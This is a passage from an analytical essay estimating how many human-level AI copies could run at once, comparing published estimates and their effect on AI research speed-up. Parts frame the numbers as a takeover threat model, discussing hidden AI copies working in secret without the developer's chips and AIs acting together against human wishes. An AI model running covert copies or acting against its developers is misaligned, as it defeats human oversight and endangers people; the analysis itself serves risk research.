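but this puts the correction on the wrong side of the division. With a value of 0.1, the denominator shrinks and the population grows tenfold, as if worse models made for more workers. The post's tables do it correctly, with the population falling as capability falls. The formula should be

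population = compute × capabilities per token ÷ inference per AGI

where "inference per AGI" is the computing power needed to produce words at a human rate. In the notation of N = sK / w, if h is the number of tokens a person gets through in a workday and c is capabilities per token, then w = h / c and

N = sKc / h

Epoch AI's numbers imply that c is between 0.03 and 0.3 for GPT-5, because a person processes 240,000 tokens in a workday and GPT-5 needs 800,000 to 8 million to do the same work. An estimate that starts from task costs should leave c out, because w already includes the extra tokens.

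### Newer models

GPT-5 was more than a year old by the end of 2026, and w changes with each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated timings for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. This suggests that w fell, but it's unclear by how much, because task time includes waiting for programs to respond and doesn't directly measure token use.

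Astra's token use can be roughly estimated from its speed. The newsletter Latent Space measured it writing 33 tokens a second, or about 120,000 an hour for $6. If Astra needed as many tokens as GPT-5, one agent would take from 50 minutes to more than eight hours to do an hour of human work. But METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. If Astra is three times faster, it spends 20 minutes on a one-hour job and can write at most 40,000 tokens in that time, or 320,000 for a full day of human work. This estimate is well below GPT-5's range and not far above the thinking-speed figure.

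That calculation assumes a single agent, but Latent Space often saw Astra divide a job among 20 to 50 agents at once. Fifty agents could finish a job in a few minutes and still write more tokens than one agent would in several hours, so a short completion time doesn't prove that w is low.

Costs also vary enormously between models. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the cost per task on one benchmark of office work ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Token prices probably explain much of this 800-fold difference. In early 2026, a million output tokens cost $0.42 from one DeepSeek model and $25 from one of Anthropic's, according to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*. If token prices differed by a similar factor here, Fable 5 would have used 10 to 15 times as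 many tokens per task. Even Fable 5 fully solved only 3% of the tasks, so a low cost per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of a workday.

### The world's chips as a workforce

With long inputs, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate about 500 million tokens a second, or 43 trillion a day.

| Conversion | Tokens per workday | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 180 million |
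| Task cost, low | 800,000 | 54 million |
| Task cost, high | 8 million | 5.4 million |

These figures assume that the AIs get every one of those chips (s = 1). They also take the task costs from GPT-5 but the 500 million tokens a second from Kimi K2.6. Mixing the two models is less of a problem because Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a capability score close to the one GPT-5 had in August 2025. Still, two models with the same score can use very different numbers of tokens to get it.

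A stronger model would not necessarily make the workforce larger. If each of its tokens takes four times as much computing, the model must use fewer than a quarter as many tokens for the same work to get more done on the same chips. However, it could also do tasks that the weaker model could not, which the table leaves out.

The brain method gives similar figures. The chips are equivalent to about 8 million H100s, or 8 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Counting three shifts a day, that is 24 million human-equivalents, or 240 million using Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain. Both totals assume that the chips run at full rated speed, which they do not.

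The choice of conversion matters just as much for the 29,000 hidden copies. Together they produce a million tokens a second, or about 86 billion a day. That equals the work of 360,000 people if we convert using human thinking speed, or 11,000 if we use the high estimate of tokens per task.

### Jobs longer than an hour

Multiplying the cost of a one-hour task by eight assumes that a day of work is equivalent to eight separate one-hour tasks. This is roughly true of the cost of human work. Ord notes that a software engineer costs about eight times as much for an eight-hour task as for a one-hour task. He uses a METR chart of performance against spending to argue that, for AI agents, the cost per hour rises as tasks get longer. His method probably overstates the cost of typical tasks, because it takes a budget large enough for the longest jobs a model completes and divides it by the length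 of job on which the model succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) studied the problem more directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two experienced contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had AI agents try to improve on a record from March 2026. For each agent, it estimated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and the agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than the human on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

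After spending more than $10,000, METR estimated the horizons at between zero and $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR retested them. A horizon of $3,000 is equivalent to about 20 hours of human work. If an agent found no more improvements after that point, by the time it had spent $10,000 it would have done less than a third of what people could do for the same money.

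A second agent may not add another $3,000 of good work. METR explains why by comparing the search for improvements to picking apples. If agents can reach only some of the apples, the first agent picks most of those and leaves few within reach of the second. Ten thousand agents would face the same limit unless they could reach different apples.

On long projects, w rises as the easy work runs out, and it can become infinite. GPT-5 could do an hour of software work for $1 to $10, but it made no progress in the speedrun, so it counted as zero human-equivalents for that job.

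AI research also needs chips to run experiments, which accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most of METR's runs. If the same chips have to generate tokens and run the experiments, they support perhaps a third to a tenth as many AI researchers as an estimate based on token output alone. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, so a better set-up would make this reduction smaller.

The range of work that AI can complete is growing quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and people compare the results with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2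 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

AIs could get around some of these limits by dividing a long project into short tasks, much as companies do with people. The low cost of one-hour tasks would then apply to most of the work. But planning the project, noticing when the plan is failing and fitting the pieces together would still be a long task.

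## Published estimates of how many human-level AIs could run at once

The best-known estimates of how many human-level AIs could run at once are older than these measurements of cost per task. In 2022 and 2023, nobody could measure how many tokens an AI needed to do a day of human work, because AIs could not yet do one. So people instead estimated how many copies of a model could run on the chips that had trained it.

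### Reusing the training chips

A developer needs a vast number of chips to train a model within a few months, and can then use them to run copies of it. If training takes C FLOP over T seconds, the chips perform C / T FLOP every second. If one copy needs r FLOP/s, the number of copies they can run is

N = C / (T × r)

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this reasoning in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) to argue that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if there were enough of them. He claimed that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

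The calculation is in a footnote. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train the AI and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run it, adapting both numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the needs of AI partly from those of the brain. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. So a developer that spent the training computation over again could keep 300 million copies running for a year. (If training had taken only 100 days, the same chips could run over a billion copies at once.)

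Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. Cotra's figure would give 30 million copies instead. The size of the training run matters more because it is harder to guess. Karnofsky imagined human-level AI arriving around 2036 and noted that a later date would only make his numbers larger. An earlier date makes them much smaller, which makes the scarcity argument look better. Epoch AI's projections put the largest possible training run of 2027 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With that figure, Karnofsky's method gives little more than a million copies running for a year.

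In 2023 Tom Davidson applied the method to an existing model, GPT-4. He assumed that its training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he used a standard rule for balancing size against training text to estimate that it had about 500 billion weights. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so GPT-4 would need 10¹² FLOP per token, and the training chips could produce 3 million tokens a second. Davidson calculated that this was enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

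The size of the model turns out not to matter here. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the chips have to run the model and then work out how to adjust it, while running it takes two. So chips that can train a model on D tokens in T seconds can write about 3D tokens in the same time. If each copy writes v tokens a second,

N = 3D / (T × v)

Davidson used a rule of 20 tokens of training text per weight, so D is 10 trillion. With T at 9.9 million seconds and v at 10, N is again about 300,000. A model ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to train in the same time, but each copy also needs ten times as much computing to run, so the number of copies stays the same unless the developer also trains on more text.

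Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many weights and train on ten times as much text. Training would then take a hundred times as much computing power, and running each copy would take ten times as much. The number of copies that could run at once would therefore grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected faster growth. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he wrote that developers would be able to run many millions of AGIs, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards at more than ten times human speed. His key assumption was that the cost of a token would stay about the same as models improved. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each make training 100 times more effective, the combined gain is a factor of 10,000, and under the usual rule the model's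 running cost would rise by the square root of that, a factor of 100. If the better algorithms also make the model 100 times cheaper to run, the cost per token stays the same, and 100 times the computing power runs 100 times as many copies. Davidson's assumptions would give only a tenfold increase. Aschenbrenner also set a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate, which further raises the count of human-equivalents.

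Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a looser estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it", each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and that this matched the size of the chip clusters he expected by about 2027. To support the speed estimate, he noted that models already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He thought the slowdown from larger models and the speedup from newer chips had roughly cancelled out so far. A few million copies at those speeds would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition of powerful AI and uses a country of 50 million geniuses in a thought experiment, but gives no calculation for that number.

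### What has changed since

Aschenbrenner was closer than Davidson about how much compute a token takes. Davidson's assumptions imply 10 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion, which is less than Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

The number of tokens in a day's work, by contrast, has risen. Davidson and Aschenbrenner both treated an AI token as worth about as much as a token of human thought or speech. From late 2024, developers released models that reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's measurements, GPT-5 needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person thinking at normal speed.

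The reuse method also assumes that chips can generate a token as easily as they can train on one. That leaves out the time they spend fetching data from memory and processing long inputs, so the count is too high.

However, developers now have far more chips than they need to train one model. Davidson's estimate uses 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which would take 3,000 H100s at their full rated speed, or perhaps 10,000 at a realistic speed. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This growth in chips outweighed the extra tokens, so Epoch AI's 2025 median of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI is higher than Davidson's 3 million copies of GPT-5, though Epoch AI counted only work that GPT-5 could do.

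### The five methods of *Counting AGIs*

*Counting AGIs* (2024) compares several ways of calculating how many human-level AIs could run at once. It is concerned with an "AI coldsnap", a period of years in which AI stays at human level after reaching it, perhaps because governments pause development or a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. In a coldsnap, the number of AIs would largely determine how much they could change. For the available computing power, the paper mostly uses Epoch AI's projection of the largest training run in each year, spread over 100 days, which comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s for 2030.

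One method, which its authors rightly liked least, fixes the ratio between the computation that trains a model and the computation that produces a token. GPT-3's ratio was 900 billion to one, which gives between 7,800 and 90,000 AGIs, depending on the word rate that counts as one person. The answer is the same for every year and every size of training run because, in the formula N = 3D / (T × v), a ratio of 900 billion fixes D at 300 billion tokens, the amount of text that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Fixing the ratio therefore assumes that the first AGI will learn from no more text than GPT-3 did.

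Another method follows Aschenbrenner in assuming that the cost of a token stays flat. It starts from an estimate, based on reports of ChatGPT's users, that OpenAI was producing about 9 million tokens a second in 2024, enough for 675,000 copies at Davidson's rate. Multiplying this by the projected growth in training runs gives 125 million AGIs for 2027 and 6 billion for 2030. The early part of the projection has held up. The method implies about 100 million tokens a second for 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 was 19 trillion a day, or 220 million a second.

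The brain method, with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per AGI, gives 450,000 for 2027 and 22 million for 2030.

The fourth calculation starts from the output of an H100 chip, which could produce about 256 GPT-4 tokens a second. If a model in 2030 had 100 times as many weights and ran a hundredth as fast, and a leading company had 102 million H100-equivalents, those chips would produce 261 million tokens a second. That would be enough for 20 to 225 million AGIs, or up to 750 million if future chips make better use of their memory. This calculation is the closest of the five to a modern estimate because it is based on real hardware, but GPT-5's low cost per token makes the hundredfold slowdown look too pessimistic.

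The final estimates do not assume that an AI token is worth as much as a human one. If an AGI needs 1,000 tokens for every one a person needs, the brain method's estimate falls from 22 million to 22,000, and the lowest chip-based estimates fall to about the same level.

Before that last correction, the main results for 2030 already range from 7,800 to 6 billion. The authors concluded that the first AGI population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods pointing to the higher end. They also averaged all their estimates across methods and years, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the most extreme values. Neither average means much, because both mix estimates for 2025 with estimates for 2034 and give more weight to methods that fill more rows of a table. The authors advise picking a year and looking at its estimates.

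### The AI 2027 forecast

In the AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the chips and money this would take. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will have 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents and will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. The share is small because the company already has more AI researchers than it can supply with chips for experiments, which take up 35% of its computing power.

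A million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. But Dean's own table for the last quarter of 2027 gives lower figures of 600,000 copies and 430 tokens a second per copy. That is about 260 million tokens a second in total, while the headline figure requires about 670 million. At 10 words a second, which Dean treats as human thinking speed, the table's figures are equivalent to 19 million people thinking around the clock.

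Unlike the reuse method, Dean's calculation starts from a chip's memory. It assumes a new chip, built for running models, with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes remain for caches, enough for about 440 copies with inputs of 20,000 tokens each. To write one token for every copy, the chip must read the weights and caches, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times a second. A thousand such chips would therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. Alternatively, spreading the model over groups of ten chips, with only ten copies per group, would give 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each, but about a fifteenth of the total output.

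Two of these assumptions raise the count. Inputs of 20,000 tokens are short for agents working on long projects. Dean also expects the best model to shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable, because AI researchers will by then be finding better algorithms very quickly. The forecast of a million copies therefore depends on the intelligence explosion that the scenario describes.

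Dean's forecasts about chips and money have been close so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million. Dean also projected that the leading company would have $14 billion in revenue in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter post by capefearadvisors that relies on leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion. Dean projected that the leader's computing would cost $16 billion, and the leaked accounts show that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

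Anthropic's revenue for 2026 was projected at $45 billion, and the company will almost certainly beat that. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and $17.0 billion for the third quarter, which leaves less than $12 billion to reach the projection in the fourth. Spending on computing is running lower than revenue would suggest. It was $8.9 billion in the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and another $9.9 billion in the third quarter. Dean's tables put computing spending for the year at $30 billion in one place and $40 billion in another, and Anthropic seems likely to finish nearer the lower figure.

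Dean got some details wrong. The forecast has xAI using all its own chips through 2027, but in 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic.

The milestones for AI's abilities are not yet due. Dean's table has a "superhuman coder" quadrupling the speed of AI research in the first quarter of 2027, and superintelligence arriving by the last quarter. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. This fits the scenario's direction, but it is a company's expectation about future models and doesn't confirm a fourfold speed-up. Accuracy about revenue is also little evidence of how many copies of a superintelligence would fit on a chip that doesn't exist yet.

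### When each answer takes more computing

Dean's forecast and the early estimates are all large because each copy needs little computation compared with what a developer's chips can supply. Inference scaling would lower these estimates by increasing the computation each copy needs. In his essay for Forethought, Ord starts from Amodei's "millions" and argues that if developers improve AI by using 100 times as much computation on each use, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, reducing millions to tens of thousands.

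The gap in the number of copies is even larger when inference scaling is compared with ordinary scaling of training. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which ten times more computation per use improves a model about as much as five times more computation in training. A hundredfold increase per use then matches about 25 times more training computation. A developer that chose the training route would need a cluster 25 times larger, and each copy of the bigger model would need about five times as much computation to run, so the cluster could run five times as many copies as before. A developer that chose inference would have the old cluster and could run a hundredth as many copies as before. Two companies could therefore have equally capable AI while one could run 500 times as many copies as the other.

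But a developer doesn't have to spend the extra computation on every task. Ord notes that it might spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra on an easy one. If one task in ten needs 100 times the normal amount and the rest need no extra, average computation per task rises by a factor of about 11, so the number of human-equivalents falls by a factor of about 11 instead of 100. How far it falls depends on the mix of work, and a takeover would surely involve plenty of routine work as well as hard problems.

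The reduction may also be temporary. A developer can let a model think for a long time, then train a new model to give the same answers without the long thinking. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by repeating this cycle. After training, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead through possible moves, well above any human player. It had also learned much of what it once needed that search to find, so it still reached 3,055 with no search at all, about the level of a professional. If language models can do the same, later copies with a new ability will need much less compute than the first ones, and the number that can run at once will recover without any new chips. Ord was unsure whether the method would work for language models or level off early.

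### Greenblatt's 20,000

*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, written in late 2024 by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates how many human-level AIs could run at once. Greenblatt calculated in terms of money rather than tokens or FLOP.

OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing that year, or $570,000 an hour. Greenblatt expected spending to triple annually, reaching about $15 million an hour in three years. He assumed that the first AI to match top human experts at work such as AI research would cost ten times as much as they do. If a human expert costs $300 an hour, the AI would cost $3,000 to do an hour's worth of the expert's work.

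So $15 million buys 5,000 hours of expert work, and it does so every hour of the day and night. A person works only about a quarter of the hours in a week, so matching 5,000 hours of work per hour around the clock takes four times as many people:

$15,000,000 ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

This is hundreds or thousands of times lower than the estimates he was answering, which were in the tens or hundreds of millions. Greenblatt called the calculation "low-effort" and meant it to illustrate how small the number could be. In reply to a comment, he guessed that such a shortage would last three months or less.

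Published accounts now make it possible to replace his projection with a real bill. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. The quarter had 2,208 hours, so the company was spending about $4.5 million an hour:

$4,500,000 ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 6,000 human-equivalents

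That covers everything Anthropic spends on computing, including training, experiments and the service it sells to customers. It also overstates the number of chips somewhat, because Anthropic bought $5 billion of the computing under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its long-term deals. If the short-term price were double the long-term price, the same chips would have cost $7.4 billion at long-term prices, and the count would be about 4,500.

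Greenblatt's projection of $15 million an hour looks sound. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares Anthropic's growth with OpenAI's, which is 3x per year. Starting from $4.5 million an hour, Anthropic would reach $15 million in the summer or autumn of 2027 at its current growth rate, or around the end of that year at OpenAI's.

### Is ten times human cost still sensible?

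The result depends far more on the price of the AI's work. The $300 and the factor of ten affect it only through their product, the $3,000 that an AI is assumed to cost for an hour's worth of expert work. If the AI cost the same as the expert, Anthropic's spending would support 60,000 human-equivalents.

AI costs far less than that on jobs it can already do. Milkweed's figure from METR's tests was about $6 for an hour of expert work, a fiftieth of Greenblatt's human wage and a five-hundredth of his AI cost. At $6 an hour, $4.5 million an hour would pay for 3 million human-equivalents. Prices also keep falling. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in one quarter.

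However, Greenblatt was asking about AI that matches the best experts at research, and most of the cheap results come from tasks that take a person hours. On METR's NanoGPT speedrun, which is much closer to research, the better agents kept pace with people up to a budget of a few thousand dollars at most and then fell behind. Models will probably need a great deal of computation for each new ability when it first appears. Ten times human cost is a reasonable guess for the first weeks or months in which AI can do the hardest work, but it is now hundreds of times too high for ordinary skilled work.

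A developer would also have little reason to run many AIs at that price. Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Dina's article. Replacing their work at ten times the cost would take $17 billion, far more than the company's whole computing bill. Greenblatt similarly suggests that it might be better to use less computation per task and get more tasks done. But AIs acting against humanity could not simply hire human experts for the hardest work. They might well pay $3,000 for an hour of top-level planning if nothing cheaper would do, and use cheap copies for everything else.

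Greenblatt's account also suggests that a small number is not entirely reassuring. If more computation keeps improving answers, by the time expert-level AI is cheap and plentiful, developers will be able to run a smaller number of AIs that are far more capable than any expert.

### The estimates side by side

The published figures are for AIs with very different abilities, running on different people's chips, so a smaller number in this table does not always mean a more pessimistic view of AI.

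| Author | Date | Count | Method | Whose chips | Assumed ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | About 300 million copies for a year | Training computation ÷ running cost based on the brain | The developer's training chips | Human level at any remote job |
| Davidson | 2023 | 300,000 copies | Training computation ÷ cost of 10 tokens a second | The chips that trained GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
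| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Perhaps 100 million human-equivalents | Flat cost per token, 100 tokens a minute | One developer's chips for running models | AGI able to work as a remote employee |
| Amodei | October 2024 | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Reuse of training chips | One developer's cluster in about 2027 | Above Nobel Prize winners in most fields |
| *Counting AGIs* | 2024 | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions | Five methods | One developer's chips | Human professional |
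| Greenblatt | Late 2024 | 20,000 human-equivalents | Spending ÷ cost of expert work | All of one developer's computing in about 2027 | Top human experts |
| Dean | April 2025 | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | Memory speed of future chips | 6% of the leading company's computing in late 2027 | Superintelligence |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | 7 million human-equivalents | Tokens per task and thinking speed | OpenAI's chips for running models | GPT-5, on tasks it can do |
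| Greenblatt's method with Anthropic's spending | Third quarter of 2026 | 6,000 human-equivalents | Spending ÷ cost of expert work | All of Anthropic's computing | Top human experts |

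## Comparisons with the number of human AI researchers

Published estimates of the AI population range from thousands to hundreds of millions, and whether any of them is "few" depends on what it is compared with. The smallest human group commonly used for comparison is AI researchers. If AIs can do as much research as those people, AI should improve faster. Better software would then let the same chips do the work of more people, and could also produce AIs able to do things that no number of the earlier ones could.

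This threshold marks the start of a process, and reaching it is far from winning a conflict. Ten thousand AIs that only do research can't overpower anyone, so the danger comes from what they might build.

The two thresholds also differ in which AIs count toward them. A takeover requires AIs that act together against human wishes, but obedient AIs speed up research as much as rebellious ones. A company could therefore pass the research threshold on purpose, with every copy following instructions, before it knows whether it can control the results.

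### How many people do AI research

*Counting AGIs* attributes recent AI progress to between thousands and tens of thousands of human researchers, and predicts that a similar number of human-level AIs would speed it up substantially. Epoch AI counts about 10,000 employees across the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. The number of researchers must be lower, since these companies also employ lawyers and salespeople. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) uses "researcher" broadly, for anyone in the company's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

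A worldwide count of AI researchers would be larger, but how much larger depends on whether it includes doctoral students, chip designers and engineers who adapt other people's models. Epoch AI gives no figure for the total but thinks its 7 million digital workers probably exceed it by a wide margin. UNESCO's 2021 science report counted nearly 9 million full-time-equivalent researchers across all fields in 2018.

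The narrow count is the most useful here because work on the most advanced models requires access to those models and to many chips. The calculations below use 10,000 people. Anthropic's spending would buy fewer human-equivalents than that by Greenblatt's method (6,000), while Epoch AI's figure of 7 million is 700 times that number.

### Diminishing returns to more researchers

Matching the headcount would be enough to double the pace of research only if twice as many researchers made twice as much progress. A simple way to allow for diminishing returns is

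R = H^λ

where H is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's, R is the resulting pace of research as a multiple of today's, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of the headcount, so 100 times as many researchers give 10 times the output.

λ can be below 1 for two reasons. First, people working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. AI copies may duplicate more work than people do, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Second, researchers need other resources, above all chips for experiments. If each reason alone would reduce λ to 0.5, together they would reduce it to 0.25.

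Suppose 10,000 AIs, each as good as a member of staff, join the 10,000 people. H is then 2, and research goes 1.41 times as fast if λ is 0.5, or 1.19 times as fast if it is 0.25. Doubling the pace takes more AIs, and a tenfold increase takes very many more:

| λ | AIs needed to double the pace | AIs needed for ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.5 | 30,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.25 | 150,000 | About 100 million |

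The threshold based on AI research therefore seems low only to someone who wants a modest speed-up or believes λ is high. The last figure in the table is as large as Aschenbrenner's estimate of how many AGIs a developer could run in total.

Fast copies partly avoid the problem. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that someone who could do everything ten times faster would get ten times as much done, whereas a team of ten does not. If research labour is speed multiplied by the number of copies to the power 0.5, then 1,000 copies at ten times human speed do about three times as much as 10,000 copies at human speed, although both groups count as 10,000 human-equivalents. But a data centre that runs fewer, faster copies produces fewer tokens in total, and faster thinking does not shorten a week-long experiment.

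Diminishing returns also set in over time, as researchers use up the easier discoveries. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews attempts to measure this with a quantity called r, on the assumption that AIs do all the research. Roughly, if doubling all the research done so far leads to software that doubles the amount of AI labour, r is 1 and progress keeps a steady pace. If r is 1.5, the same doubling of research multiplies AI labour by 2.8, and progress accelerates. The review cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, though the data are limited and the models simple.

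The condition r > 1 does not depend on the initial number of AIs, so a small population could set off the same acceleration as a large one, though it would start more slowly. With λ at 0.5, a hundredth as many AIs would begin at a tenth of the pace. If AIs can do all the research, a shortage of copies delays the acceleration without preventing it.

### The chips that experiments need

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Dean's forecast, experiments take 35% of the leading company's computing power, while running the AI researchers takes 6%.

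This would be a particular problem for AIs working in secret, since the developer wouldn't give them chips as it does its official researchers. If experiments took 70% to 90% of the computing, which was their share of the cost in most of METR's NanoGPT runs, the 29,000 hidden copies in the earlier example would need between 53,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents instead of 16,000.

How much the limit matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

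software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, and ten times as fast if that number also increases tenfold.

Greenblatt's formula also implies that, when AIs do all the work, the best split of chips is 55% for thinking and 45% for experiments. Dean's company gives thinking only about 15% of the computing it uses for the two. By the formula, it could speed up its research by about 55% just by moving chips from experiments to thinking. Dean evidently expects extra AI researchers to add much less than the formula implies.

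Economists describe this kind of disagreement with the "elasticity of substitution", σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. Above 1, the two are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one sets a ceiling. If H is labour and E is experiment compute, both as multiples of today's, and the two have equal weight, the pace of progress is

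R = (½H^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of H × E.) Holding E at 1 gives very different results for the same increase in researchers:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 4.3 times the pace | 30 times | No ceiling |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No ceiling |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

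In the bottom row, a hundred million AI researchers would be hardly better than a million.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, research compute and labour were substitutes. In their other model, which accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art AI systems, the two were complements. Which result applies depends on whether experiments on small AI systems are good enough. If they are, researchers can keep testing ideas on a fixed stock of chips indefinitely. If researchers have to test ideas on something close to the latest system, experiments need more compute with each generation, and the same chips can run fewer of them.

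The data cover only four companies over eleven years, and for nearly all of that time humans supplied the labour. No company had a hundred times as many researchers as it could supply with chips, so the data provide little evidence about the right-hand side of the table.

People who expect experiments to matter less than this argue that good researchers waste few of them. By thinking more, researchers can catch a bug before it ruins a run, pick the test that will settle a question, or stop a hopeless experiment early. AI agents probably have plenty of room to improve at this, since METR thought its own agents ran experiments wastefully. But these savings are limited, because ideas still have to be tested. Tadepalli argues that researchers need compute to tell which ideas work, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

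OpenAI's September report partly supports the sceptics' view. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other limits fall away. It also says that new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model in August. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Researchers moved other models onto the chips, which made up about 85% of the drop. They did this so quickly that they must already have had other work waiting to run.

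The evidence about r also gives less support for an intelligence explosion once the compute used for experiments is taken into account. Historically, experiment compute grew along with the number of researchers. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 reflect both, and labour has only the 0.55 weight in Greenblatt's formula, extra AI labour on fixed chips would have an r of about 0.66 to 1.05. Progress would slow down over most of that range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of chips for training could be a separate limit on progress, even if the research went well.

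### Anthropic's speed-up in 2026

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

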